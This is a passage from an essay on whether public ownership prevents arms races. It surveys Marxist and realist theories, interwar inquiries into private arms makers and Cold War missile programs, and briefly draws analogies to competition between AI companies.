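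In an ordinary capitalist country, a shortage of shoes raises their price, and the higher profit attracts money and workers into making shoes. Exchange and competition thus divide up the society's labor, a process Marx called the law of value. Cliff found no such process inside the Soviet Union. A shortage might raise the price of shoes there too, but the factories would make more only if the planners decided to. Taken alone, the country worked like "one big factory" under a single management.

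Cliff then asked why the planners chose steel and machinery over shoes. He thought that without foreign rivals, they could have divided up the Soviet Union's labor however they liked. Rivals forced them to hold down wages, improve technology and build heavy industry, just as competition forces a private company to cut costs and invest.

This competition was mainly military, in tanks and aircraft more than in goods for sale. Cliff's figures in *State Capitalism in Russia*, given in current prices, show that Soviet foreign trade fell by two thirds between 1930 and 1937, while industrial output grew several times over. A private manufacturer does not care whether it makes guns or butter if the profit is the same, but a state preparing for war needs the guns themselves.

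Cliff's theory therefore predicts that countries with publicly owned economies will race one another as companies do, as long as there are several such countries and their workers do not hold power. The competition would end if a single owner held the whole world's economy. Bukharin had compared such a world to a slave economy without a slave market. Cliff saw no reason to think such a world could exist, and said that if it did, Marxism would have been wrong.

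### Does this stretch the word "capitalism"?

The Belgian economist Ernest Mandel (1969) attacked this theory in a pamphlet against Cliff's ally Michael Kidron. Mandel followed Leon Trotsky in regarding the Soviet Union as a workers' state that a privileged bureaucracy had taken over. He pointed out that competition between Rome and Carthage had not made them capitalist. In his view, capitalism requires firms that must sell their products on a market, and only about 1 percent of Soviet output was involved in trade with advanced capitalist countries.

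Mandel asked readers to imagine that the workers of General Motors took over the company and stopped selling cars to outsiders. The capitalists around them would threaten to take it back, so the workers would have to make weapons and keep up with foreign technology. This would be true whether they ran the company democratically or a gang of foremen and engineers had seized control. Mandel concluded that a country can arm under outside pressure without becoming capitalist.

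His example supports part of Cliff's argument, because it shows that public ownership does not free a country from a race while hostile rivals remain. Mandel disagreed with Cliff about the source of that hostility. He traced it to capitalism, so he should have expected it to fade once every contestant was a workers' state.

Harman (1969), in *The Inconsistencies of Ernest Mandel*, defended Cliff's theory by arguing that competition is capitalist when it forces rivals to keep reorganizing production to match each other's methods. Rome and Carthage fought without having to reorganize their farms and workshops in this way, but the Soviet Union did have to keep up with its rivals' methods. Harman quoted Stalin on the need to catch up with the advanced countries within ten years: "Either we do it or they crush us."

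Harman's best evidence is a change in the Soviet Union. The state already owned most large industry in the 1920s, and foreign powers already threatened it, but until 1928 wages and investment depended mainly on pressures inside the country. Then the government decided to build heavy industry in competition with the West. It cut wages, sped up work and forced tens of millions of peasant farms into collectives. Harman says this response was not automatic, since part of the leadership, led by Bukharin, resisted it. So public ownership neither caused the race nor prevented it, and the decision to join depended partly on which side of the leadership won.

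Harman's test excludes Rome, so the theory does not treat every armed rivalry as capitalist. But modern weapons depend on modern industry, and any country in a serious arms race today has to keep reorganizing production to match its rivals. Nearly every modern contestant therefore counts as capitalist because it is in the race, which makes the claim that capitalism causes modern arms races impossible to disprove. A 1990 article in International Socialism, a journal of Cliff's followers, accepted that many things in Russia did not fit Marx's *Capital* but argued that the country should be judged by its place in the world economy.

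The label we give the Soviet economy matters less for the question of ownership, because Cliff and Harman expected state-owned economies to race one another.

### Waltz: rivalry without a common authority

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz expected the same for a different reason. In *Man, the State and War* (1959), he sorted explanations of war into three "images", based on whether the cause was human nature, the internal makeup of states (such as dictatorship or capitalism), or anarchy, meaning the lack of a common ruler over states.

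He illustrated the third image with a story from Rousseau. Five hungry men agree to trap a stag, which would feed them all but takes all five to catch. When a hare comes within reach of one man, he grabs it and the stag escapes. He would prefer a share of the stag, but he cannot be sure that the others would stay at their posts if a hare ran past them. States face a similar problem, as in the security dilemma.

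Waltz devoted a chapter to the socialists of 1914. Their parties had promised to resist a European war, but when it came, most backed their own governments, often because they believed their country was defending itself. He also noted that Marx and Engels expected states to wither away under socialism. Their theory therefore tied peace to the disappearance of states, and gave little reason to think that several socialist states would live together peacefully.

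Waltz would expect rivalry to continue even if every contestant were publicly owned, as long as the owners were separate states. He differs from Cliff mainly over what would end the rivalry. Cliff looked to workers' revolutions that spread across borders, while Waltz thought only a common authority could remove the underlying problem and doubted that states would create one.

The lack of a world government does not explain why some states race and others don't. The United States spent heavily to counter Soviet nuclear weapons but did not build up its forces against British ones, though no authority stood above any of the three countries. Waltz accepted this limit. He called the lack of a world government a permissive cause of war, meaning that it allows wars to happen, and looked for the immediate causes in the policies of particular states.

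### China and the Soviet Union

When Waltz published his book, the Soviet Union and China were still allies. Both were run by communist parties, and the state owned nearly all large industry in both. Neither had private arms makers or investors looking for colonies. If such arms makers and investors made countries arm, the two should have had little reason to arm against each other.

The Soviet Union and China signed an alliance in 1950, and in 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a sample atomic bomb. It withdrew the offer in June 1959 and recalled more than a thousand technical advisers the next year. China tested its own bomb in October 1964. So even under public ownership, the leading state stopped sharing its most important technology with an ally it no longer trusted.

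China and the Soviet Union both moved troops to their border. On March 2, 1969, Chinese soldiers ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao Island, which the Russians call Damansky, and killed about 30 men. A larger battle followed two weeks later, with tanks and artillery, and the two sides fought again in Central Asia that August. The same month, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. China dug shelters under its cities and had already been moving factories deep inland. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had more than 40 divisions near the border, up from about a dozen in the early 1960s.

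This is hard to reconcile with Mandel's view that the threat to workers' states comes from capitalism. His pamphlet came out five months after the fighting on the island. Trotskyists usually blamed the split on the nationalism of the two ruling bureaucracies. That may be partly right, but it implies that replacing private owners with state officials is not enough to prevent an arms buildup.

Cliff's theory can accommodate the split more easily. In December 1969 Harman wrote that state-owned economies were now imposing competition on one another as well, and gave Soviet and Chinese defense preparations as his example. But he offered this explanation after the split had happened, and it depends on counting both countries as capitalist. Similarly, the Chinese leadership began to argue in the 1960s that the Soviet Union had restored capitalism, which would also explain how one socialist country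 could threaten another.

Waltz's theory holds up best, because it allowed for such a conflict before the conflict became public and without redefining anything. It doesn't explain the timing, though. China and the Soviet Union were allies in 1950, close to war in 1969 and reconciled in 1989. In all three years, no common authority stood above them and the state owned their heavy industry. But their politics changed. They had quarreled over how to deal with the United States, who should lead the communist movement, and a border that the Russian Empire had imposed on China. Lorenz Lüthi's *The Sino-Soviet Split* (2008) gives the greatest weight to ideology and to Mao's use of it at home.

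The Sino-Soviet split is a good test of public ownership because both states plainly owned the factories. It shows that states with publicly owned industry can arm against each other and even fight. Bukharin and Cliff could fairly reply that the split is not evidence about real socialism, since workers controlled neither government. Nor does it show that such states race harder than capitalist ones, because nobody knows what a capitalist Russia and a capitalist China would have done. China also remained far behind in nuclear weapons and did not try to match the Soviet arsenal.

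### Thompson: the weapons institutions

In 1980 NATO was preparing to station new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and the Soviet Union was already deploying its own. The British historian E. P. Thompson, a leading campaigner against both, thought the arms race no longer served anyone's interests. In an essay that year, "Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization," he argued that Marxists were wrong to keep looking for a ruling class pursuing a rational aim.

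Thompson thought the arms race was driven by the institutions that make and justify weapons: laboratories, arms industries, military services, security agencies and their propagandists. A new weapon takes many years to develop, so its designers have to start before they know what the other side will build, and they have a successor in mind by the time it is ready. Each side's hard-liners use the other side's weapons to defend their own budgets. Thompson thought that profit mattered more in the United States and that bureaucracy and ideology mattered more in the Soviet Union, but that the results were much alike. He called the tendency exterminism because he expected it to end in mass death.

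On this view, a race would continue even if states owned every contestant, because the Soviet weapons institutions had no shareholders and kept building weapons anyway. Leaders would also find it hard to stop, since they belonged to those institutions or depended on them. Thompson hoped that a popular movement across both blocs would end the arms race.

The critic Raymond Williams supported nuclear disarmament but thought Thompson had made the weapons sound like a force of nature. He argued that governments had decided to build them for purposes they could explain, and that people who treat a technology as unstoppable no longer ask who chose it. He therefore wanted to connect disarmament with wider changes in society. By his reasoning, public ownership would affect a race only if it changed who made the decisions and what they wanted.

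Others objected that the two sides were not alike. The Soviet dissidents Roy and Zhores Medvedev argued that their government had mostly reacted to American advances. Mike Davis, an American Marxist, thought nuclear weapons served Washington by protecting its freedom to intervene against revolutions in poorer countries. Fred Halliday, a scholar of international relations, traced the Cold War to a real conflict between two social systems. If Halliday was right, that source of rivalry would disappear in a world where every contestant was publicly owned, but the fighting of 1969 shows that rivalry had other sources too.

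In 1987 the American and Soviet governments agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, including the ones Thompson had campaigned against. Both sides still had arms industries and military services that could press for more weapons, but political leaders who wanted an agreement could overrule them, as Williams's argument would suggest. Many of those leaders had also faced years of protest from the movement Thompson helped to build.

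## The attempt to end arms races by nationalizing arms makers, 1919 to 1939

Thompson blamed everyone who made or justified weapons, in both state and private laboratories. Between the world wars, many people blamed mainly the private companies. If these companies stirred up arms races to sell weapons, states might calm the races by nationalizing the companies. Officials in Geneva, Washington and London investigated the idea, and France tried it.

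### The Mulliner affair

In early 1909 the British government came to believe Germany was secretly building dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the time, ahead of its published schedule. Britain expected to have 18 by the spring of 1912 and had assumed Germany would have 13. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, now thought Germany would have 17 and possibly 21, but when that spring came Germany had ten. By then, after a public campaign with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait," Parliament had paid for eight new dreadnoughts, twice as many as the government had firmly planned.

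H. H. Mulliner was one of the people who raised the alarm. He managed the Coventry Ordnance Works, which made guns and gun mountings and was short of orders. From 1906 he warned officials that the German arms maker Krupp was expanding its gun factory, and in March 1909 he told the prime minister so in person. Ten days later the government published larger naval estimates. Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, an account by campaigners against the arms trade, treats his warnings as the main cause. Hansard (1909) records that a member of Parliament asked the navy minister that July to find work for Coventry's idle plant. Mulliner then described his part in letters to The Times and became the standard example of an arms maker who frightened his country into buying weapons.

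The Admiralty's files give a different account. Seligmann, in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, found that the navy had known about Krupp's expansion since 1905 and distrusted Mulliner because he stood to profit. On Mulliner's first letter, a senior officer wrote that he wanted confirmation from "an unprejudiced source." The navy relied mostly on its attaché in Berlin and on Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer. When a shipyard in Danzig refused to let Dawson in, he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw the beginnings of a battleship that Germany was not due to order until April.

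However, Dawson was also a senior executive at Vickers. The navy had trusted him and discounted Mulliner, although Vickers stood to gain as much from British orders as Mulliner's company did. Dawson and the attaché were right in this case. Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of the German navy office, admitted that he had promised two contracts early. He said he had done it to get a better price, and that the Danzig yard had started work early to avoid laying off its workers.

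The Admiralty wrongly assumed that Germany would also finish these ships early. German yards still needed 36 to 40 months for a large ship, partly because nearly all the armor came from one group of companies, which had no competitors and often delivered late.

Commercial motives therefore contributed to the scare, but some of them were German and involved no false reports. A state shipyard might also have started building early to keep its workers.

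### The League of Nations lists the objections

In Article 8 of its founding Covenant, the members of the League of Nations agreed in 1919 that private arms manufacture was "open to grave objections." They asked the League's Council to advise on preventing its evil effects, with regard for members that could not make their own weapons. A League commission listed six objections in 1921. Critics accused arms companies of:

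- stirring up war scares and persuading their own countries to arm
- bribing officials at home and abroad
- spreading false reports about other countries' military programs
- influencing public opinion through newspapers they controlled
- forming international rings that sped up the arms race by playing countries off against one another
- forming international trusts that raised the price of weapons

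Campaigners often quoted this list as the League's own verdict. The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, corrected them in 1934, telling Parliament that the commission had set out arguments on both sides and had been unable to decide whether to recommend abolishing private manufacture (Hansard, 1934). Britain was a leading arms exporter, so Simon had a reason to play down the charges, but he described the commission's conclusion correctly.

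If private arms makers had been abolished, countries without arms factories would have had to buy from a foreign government, which might refuse them, or build factories of their own. Public ownership could therefore have spread arms production to more countries. In 1933, the League's disarmament conference considered a draft that applied the same controls to state and private factories, but the conference failed after Germany walked out.

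### The Nye Committee

In September 1934, a US Senate committee led by Gerald Nye of North Dakota opened hearings on the arms industry. It questioned nearly two hundred witnesses, according to the Boston Public Library, and could obtain companies' private letters.

The Nye Committee (1936) agreed unanimously that almost every American arms company it investigated had at times, in effect, bribed foreign officials. It found several companies that had fought proposals to limit arms and none that had supported one. American shipbuilders paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, who worked against the Geneva naval conference of 1927. Three of the shipbuilders had $53.7 million of cruiser orders at stake at the time. Shearer claimed credit when the conference failed, though Britain and the United States also disagreed about how many cruisers each needed.

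The best evidence that companies made races worse came from South America and China. Vickers sold warships to Chile, and the American company Electric Boat sold submarines to Chile's rival Peru. When the two countries settled a border dispute, an Electric Boat executive complained to Vickers about the "pernicious activities" of the US State Department, which had helped to reconcile them. In China, a Boeing agent sold ten planes to the government in Canton and reported that this was "quite a stimulant" to sales to the rival government in Nanking. The companies profited from a security dilemma, because each sale gave the buyer's frightened rival a reason to buy.

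American officials often helped arms companies. The War Department encouraged exports of modern weapons, even at some cost to military secrecy, to keep the companies in business until the next war. Shearer testified that an admiral had urged him to go to Geneva, and the navy did not deny that he had confidential documents there. Replacing the companies with state factories would not have removed these officials or their wish for a larger navy.

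The senators split four to three on ownership. In the US Senate's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936), the majority recommended that the government own enough plants to build all its warships and to make its armor plate, shells, gunpowder and small arms in peacetime. It gave several reasons:

- Companies could easily evade regulation. A 1934 law limited profits on warships to 11.1 percent of cost, after profits on cruisers ordered in 1927 had reached 37 percent. But the shipbuilders were already meeting to agree on how to count their costs, and checking their figures would have taken a small army of accountants.
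- To control the companies' foreign sales, the government would have to control their management, which the majority thought it could not do while they were private.
- The Army and Navy should be free from pressure by their suppliers.

The majority left aircraft out of its plan because aircraft designs were still changing quickly, unlike those of guns or armor plate. By that reasoning, AI would be a poor candidate for public ownership today.

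The minority accepted everything the committee had found about the companies but feared that public ownership would produce more weapons. It argued that towns with government plants would press Washington to keep them busy whether or not the country needed the arms. Officials would also want high output, because it lowers the cost of each weapon. The minority also warned that if private companies stopped making arms, the country might not be able to produce enough in a war.

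The majority answered that the government already built half its warships and made its own rifles without producing too many of either. The majority also said that the Navy could equip its yards for "a considerable naval race" for as little as $23.6 million. Even supporters of public ownership were thinking about how to win a race as well as how to prevent one. Congress did not nationalize the industry, but from 1935 it passed laws restricting arms exports to countries at war.

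### The British Royal Commission

Britain appointed its own inquiry in February 1935, under the retired judge Sir John Bankes. Its members could not compel witnesses to appear, as the American senators could. Arming All Sides' *The Arms Trade on Trial* (2014) describes how the inquiry heard first from opponents of the private arms trade, then from the companies and finally from government departments.

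The witnesses who opposed private arms manufacture had different aims. Peace campaigners argued that companies created war scares to sell weapons, and they expected public ownership to lead to fewer arms. Christopher Addison, who had been minister of munitions during the First World War, expected it to make supply more reliable. He wanted a state monopoly mainly because private companies had failed to make enough weapons until the government took charge.

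The companies did not help their own case. Harry McGowan, chairman of Imperial Chemical Industries, acknowledged that the company sold chemicals to both China and Japan during their conflict and said he had "no objection to selling to both sides." J. A. Spender, a member of the commission, later wrote that hearing the companies' defense made him take the scandals more seriously. The companies' most influential supporter was Sir Maurice Hankey, secretary to the Cabinet and its defense committee. Hankey said the private arms trade was less sinister and less powerful than its critics thought, and that he had a "terror" of abolishing it, according to the United Press Association's *Arms Commission*.

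The commission's unanimous report, published in November 1936, rejected nationalization. The Spectator's *The State and the Arms Industry* (1936) explains that the main reason was that production had to expand very quickly in an emergency. Foreign orders kept spare plants and skilled workers available in peacetime, and civilian factories could switch to weapons, as car engine makers were already doing for aircraft. A complete state monopoly would have had to take over much of this civilian industry. The commission instead proposed a minister to supervise arms supply, limits on profits, and stricter export licenses.

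Arming All Sides blames Hankey for the commission's caution, because he insisted that admitting abuses would harm national security. But any reform that might disrupt production had also become harder to defend, because Germany sent troops into the demilitarized Rhineland in March 1936, during the hearings, and Britain was starting to rearm. In 1937 the government accepted the case against a state monopoly and, according to Hansard (1937), declined to commit to nationalizing arms production in wartime. It did not set up a Ministry of Supply until 1939.

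### France takes over its arms makers

In France, a left-wing coalition called the Popular Front came to power in June 1936 under the Socialist Léon Blum. On August 11 it passed a law allowing the government to nationalize arms factories. The law's supporters wanted to take the profit out of war, and the air minister, Pierre Cot, also wanted to modernize an aircraft industry made up of many small, old-fashioned companies.

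The Spectator (1936) noted that by October the government had made little use of its new power. Over the next year it took over several important factories, including Schneider's artillery workshops at Le Creusot and Renault's tank workshop near Paris. It also merged most airframe makers into six regional companies with the state as majority owner, but the main makers of aircraft engines stayed private.

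Less than a month after passing the law, the government adopted a four-year arms program worth 14 billion francs, more than its generals had asked for. Germany had just extended compulsory military service from one year to two. The government saw no contradiction between public ownership and faster rearmament.

The table gives approximate aircraft production, based on figures by the historian Richard Overy.

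| | 1936 | 1937 | 1938 | 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 900 | 700 | 1,400 | 3,200 |
| Britain | 1,900 | 2,200 | 2,800 | 7,900 |
| Germany | 5,100 | 5,600 | 5,200 | 8,300 |
| Soviet Union | 3,600 | 3,600 | 7,500 | 10,400 |

French aircraft output fell in 1937, and opponents blamed nationalization. Reorganizing the factories probably delayed production, but they were also switching to new models and a shorter working week, and the air force had not yet placed many large orders. Output rose more than fourfold over the next two years, after the government approved a much larger air program in March 1938. British production, which stayed mostly private but received a lot of government money, rose almost as steeply. Both countries were responding to Germany, and the figures show no clear sign that public ownership slowed the arms race.

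France was a hard test of the idea, however, because it nationalized its arms makers alone while a neighboring government was preparing for war. Many supporters had wanted all countries to nationalize together, but nobody tried that.

### The Soviet arms industry

The Soviet Union had no private arms makers, yet in January 1930 one of its leading commanders, Mikhail Tukhachevsky, proposed a force with 50,000 tanks and 40,000 aircraft. Stalin dismissed the plan as "red militarism." In 1931 Japan occupied Manchuria, on the Soviet border. Soviet factories built roughly 3,000 tanks the next year, and Stalin apologized to Tukhachevsky. Tukhachevsky did not stand to profit from arms sales, and a foreign threat helped persuade the state to build much of the arsenal he had proposed.

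The Soviet government also did some of the things that critics blamed on private companies. The Nye Committee complained that the American chemical company du Pont had known about German gunpowder exports that broke the Treaty of Versailles but had not told the State Department. From the mid-1920s until 1933, the Soviet Union secretly let the German military test aircraft, tanks and poison gas on its territory, which broke the same treaty. From 1936 it sold weapons to one side in the Spanish Civil War for gold. Its motives were more political than commercial, but its actions still spread weapons.

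### Did the companies cause the races or make them worse?

Most historians doubt that private arms makers caused the great powers' arms races. Clive Trebilcock argued in 1970 that British companies had much less influence over policy than their critics believed. David Stevenson's *Armaments and the Coming of War* (1996) attributes the buildup before 1914 mainly to governments' responses to diplomatic crises and to each other's forces. The Nye Committee itself found no evidence that arms makers alone had started wars.

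The timing of Britain's arms orders is also evidence against the companies being the main cause. In the 1920s British arms makers wanted orders at least as badly as Mulliner had, but the Treasury refused to pay for many new ships and much of the industry withered. Orders returned in the 1930s because Japan and Germany had become more threatening. The companies wanted to sell weapons in both decades, so their wish for profit can't explain why Britain armed in one and not the other.

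But the companies also played an active part. *Armaments Firms, the State* describes increasingly close collaboration between the Admiralty and the big companies before 1914, and disputes the view that the Admiralty simply dictated terms to them. Dawson's work as an informant is consistent with this account. Foreign salesmen could have a larger effect in countries that bought their weapons abroad, such as Peru and Chile, because a single order might upset the local balance of power and a bribe might be enough to win the order.

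The evidence that companies worsened arms races is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they caused them. Public ownership could have ended some of the bribery and lobbying against arms limits, but military services, arms workers and frightened governments would still have had their own reasons to want more weapons.

The comparison between arms makers and AI companies is also limited because they have different customers. Governments bought nearly all battleships, so Vickers and Krupp could not have kept a naval race going without state orders. AI companies also use foreign rivals to argue for government help, but they earn most of their money from private customers and could keep racing each other even if every government lost interest. Nationalizing AI companies would therefore remove a rivalry between companies that mattered much less in the arms industry.

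## Cold War weapons programs: races run and limited by states

During the Cold War, only governments bought nuclear weapons, and the Soviet state also owned the laboratories and factories that made them. Private profit therefore had less influence on the nuclear arms race than on earlier arms races.

### The Manhattan Project outlives its rival

In August 1939, less than a year after German chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The American effort to build one before Germany did became the Manhattan Project, a government program under the Army that cost about $2 billion. Private companies built and ran many of its plants, but not always for profit. DuPont, which the Nye Committee had criticized a few years before, took a fee of one dollar on top of its costs.

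For most of the war, the Manhattan Project's leaders firmly believed they were racing Germany, according to OSTI's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, an official American history. Unless they knew otherwise, they assumed that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with all of German industry behind them, the Nuclear Museum explains. But the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and they never built a large industrial program, according to the museum's *The Race for the Bomb*.

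The Americans learned this from the Alsos Mission, a team that followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for evidence of German atomic research. In November 1944 the team found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was far behind even in reactor research. In an account the U.S. Army quotes, Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, later pointed out that the discovery came eight months before the first American test.

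The project did not slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, because Germany was no longer a threat, but almost nobody followed. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, later testified that its staff never worked harder than after Germany surrendered. They hoped to end the war with Japan, which was not close to building a bomb. Officials also had to justify spending $2 billion, and some expected the bomb to give them an advantage over the Soviet Union.

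So fear of a rival started the project, but the work no longer depended on that fear by the time it was nearly finished. The project might have ended differently if the news from Strasbourg had come in 1942, before the government had built the factories.

American intelligence then made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet program. The historian Houghton describes a consensus that the Soviet Union would probably not have a bomb before 1953, but it tested one in August 1949, with help from spies at Los Alamos. Five months later President Truman announced that the United States would work on the hydrogen bomb.

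### Three explanations of arms buildups

Scholars of arms races, including Buzan and Herring (1998), in *The Arms Dynamic in World Politics*, usually compare three explanations:

- Action and reaction: a state arms because its rival does.
- Domestic interests: military services, laboratories, manufacturers and politicians want weapons for reasons of their own. Thompson's theory of weapons institutions is a strong version of this.
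- Technological momentum: once a weapon becomes possible, a state builds it whether or not it needs it.

If action and reaction were the whole explanation, a state would slow down when it learned that its rival was weaker than it had feared, whereas under the other two explanations it would carry on.

Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, used two of these explanations in a September 1967 speech. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) quotes him on the "mad momentum" of new nuclear weapons and on how each side's buildup triggers a reaction from the other. According to the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, he argued that heavy missile defenses would only make the Soviet Union add enough missiles to overcome them. He then announced a smaller missile defense, supposedly against China. Congress and the military chiefs had been pressing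 for a system, so domestic interests also help explain the speech.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik. The United States responded by starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA publication. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were mass-producing the missiles. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, and John F. Kennedy used it against the Republicans in the 1960 election.

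The table compares American estimates of Soviet ICBM launchers with the later evidence. The 1960 forecasts come from the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* and the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The September 1961 figures come from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

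| | 1961 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, August 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, August 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, August 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Later evidence | no more than 6 | 105–120 |

The Soviet Union built only six launch pads for its first ICBM, by RussianSpaceWeb's count, because the missile was so cumbersome. The last 1963 figure is an American count from that October, which the State Department also published.

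Bird and Bird observe that the worst exaggerations came from the Air Force, the service most likely to benefit from them. It wanted money for bombers and long-range missiles, and its forecast for 1961 was more than 30 times too high. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest figures, but these were still about eight times too high. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet its forecast was much closer to the Air Force's. Self-interest therefore explains why the estimates differed better than it explains why they were all wrong. They were wrong mainly because of Soviet secrecy. In the 1960 estimate, analysts admitted that they had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviet Union was building missiles.

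In 1961, satellite photographs and intelligence from a Soviet colonel who spied for the West showed that the missile gap favored the United States. Bird and Bird think it probably had since 1959.

The American buildup did not slow at this point, as it should have if it had been only a reaction to Soviet missiles. In December 1962, McNamara advised Kennedy to "buy twice what any reasonable person would say is required," according to Arms Control Wonk. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 656 missiles on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers, according to McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967). The forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200 weapons, and McNamara said that 400 could destroy a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

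McNamara later said that the United States prepared for the worst because it could not know what the Soviet Union would build in the next five or ten years. This was still action and reaction, but the United States was reacting to an arsenal that the Soviet Union might build, and almost any number of missiles could be justified that way. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter called the action-reaction theory a "portentous tautology" for much the same reason.

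The Soviet Union kept adding missiles after the American missile force stopped growing. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008), which draws on Soviet archives, counts 1,254 Soviet ICBMs in 1970 and 1,416 in 1976. Harold Brown, a later defense secretary, complained that the Soviet Union built up whether or not the United States did. Payne (2021) makes the same criticism in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*. But the Soviet Union had started far behind, and the United States was still building up its forces by putting several warheads on each missile instead of adding missiles.

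In the 1970s the United States again overestimated Soviet missiles, this time their accuracy. Its satellites could by then count the missiles but not measure how accurate they were. American analysts thought the improved Soviet models would typically land within 220 to 280 meters of their targets. In Soviet tests the figure was 350 to 400 meters, a large difference when the target is a concrete silo. Podvig estimates that it took until 1991 for Soviet missiles to be able to destroy as many American silos as US intelligence had thought they could a decade earlier. By then the fear of Soviet missiles had helped bring about two new American missiles, the MX and Trident II, and eventually the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defense program.

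### Three services, three missiles

The US government was a single buyer, but its military services competed with one another almost as companies do. In 1955 the Pentagon approved two missiles with a range of about 1,500 miles, Thor for the Air Force and Jupiter for the Army and Navy. The Navy disliked the idea of liquid fuel on ships, and in late 1956 it left the Jupiter program to develop its own solid-fuel missile, Polaris, for submarines. The defense secretary, Charles Wilson, decided that the Air Force would operate Jupiter, which left the Army developing a missile it would not be allowed to use.

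In 1957 Wilson tried to end the rivalry by merging Thor and Jupiter. *Time* reported that he gave the job to a committee of three that included the generals in charge of both programs. They did not agree on a merger. A few days before Sputnik, an association of Air Force supporters accused the Army of "half-truths" about its launches and mocked its "muzzleloader approach" to missiles, according to Papers Past's *U.S. Missile Programme*.

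After Sputnik, Wilson's successor ordered both missiles into production. The domestic rivalry survived because no one wanted to cancel a missile while the Soviet Union seemed to be ahead. The United States sent 60 Thors to Britain and 45 Jupiters to Italy and Turkey. It withdrew them all in 1963, having promised to remove the ones in Turkey as part of the deal that ended the Cuban missile crisis.

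Polaris turned out much better because its submarines were hard for an enemy to find, so the United States no longer had to fear losing all its missiles in a surprise attack. A single national program might have chosen Thor or Jupiter and never built Polaris. Competition under one owner therefore had some of the advantages of a market as well as its waste. Those advantages are one reason governments sometimes encourage such competition. In 1952, for example, the US government set up a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore, California, partly to compete with Los Alamos.

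American missiles don't show what full public ownership would do, because private companies built them. Douglas made Thor, Chrysler made Jupiter and Lockheed made Polaris, and all three companies had reasons to lobby. But government engineers at the Army's Redstone Arsenal had designed Jupiter, and the Army fought for it as hard as the Air Force fought for Thor.

### Soviet industry without shareholders

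Only the Soviet programs offer a test of full state ownership. Soviet missiles came from state design bureaus led by powerful chief designers. In September 1964, Khrushchev watched tests of two competing ICBMs, Vladimir Chelomei's UR-200 and Mikhail Yangel's R-36. RussianSpaceWeb recounts that he then canceled the UR-200, even though his son worked for Chelomei, which shows that a determined state owner could end a contest between its own bureaus.

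Khrushchev lost power a few weeks later, and his successors found it harder to choose. From the late 1960s, generals, designers and ministers argued over the next generation of missiles in what people at the time called the "small civil war." They agreed to put missiles with several warheads in silos strong enough to survive an attack. But the Soviet Union then deployed three new types at about the same time, and two of them, one from Yangel's bureau and one from Chelomei's, did much the same job.

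After the Cold War, a Pentagon contractor interviewed former Soviet officers and officials about such decisions, and Burr and Savranskaya (2009) summarize the interviews in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. They said that arms factories delivered more weapons than the armed forces had asked for, including some the forces did not want, and that the design bureaus had an "internal arms race." When Dmitri Ustinov, who had run the arms industry, became defense minister in 1976, one general thought the enemy had taken over the armed forces. When someone proposed building fewer missiles, industry officials objected that workers would lose their jobs, much as the minority on the Nye Committee had predicted for government arms plants.

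Many of these witnesses were officers with a grudge against industry. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded that industry had so much power. The witnesses also said they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first, which would have been a reason to build missiles even without pressure from industry.

Fear of the other side best explains why both countries built large missile forces and kept them. Domestic interests better explain why they built so many missiles, of so many kinds. Technological momentum is the weakest of the three explanations, because governments canceled weapons that their engineers could build, including the UR-200. The strongest evidence for it is the multiple warhead, which became common just as it became harder to justify.

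### What the two sides agreed to limit

| Treaty | What it limited | How each side could check | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban (1963) | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Air samples, seismographs, satellites | Underground tests |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Missile defenses, to two sites and 200 interceptors each | Satellites | Missiles for attack |
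| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | No inspections | Research for defense |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | All land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites and inspections on site | Longer-range missiles, and missiles on ships and aircraft |

Kennedy and Khrushchev both said they wanted to ban all nuclear tests. But a small underground test can look like an earthquake, so the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. Khrushchev offered no more than three. Their treaty therefore banned only the tests they could detect from a distance. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not slow the development of weapons. Both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before. The American military chiefs had supported the treaty partly in return for a promise of vigorous underground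 testing.

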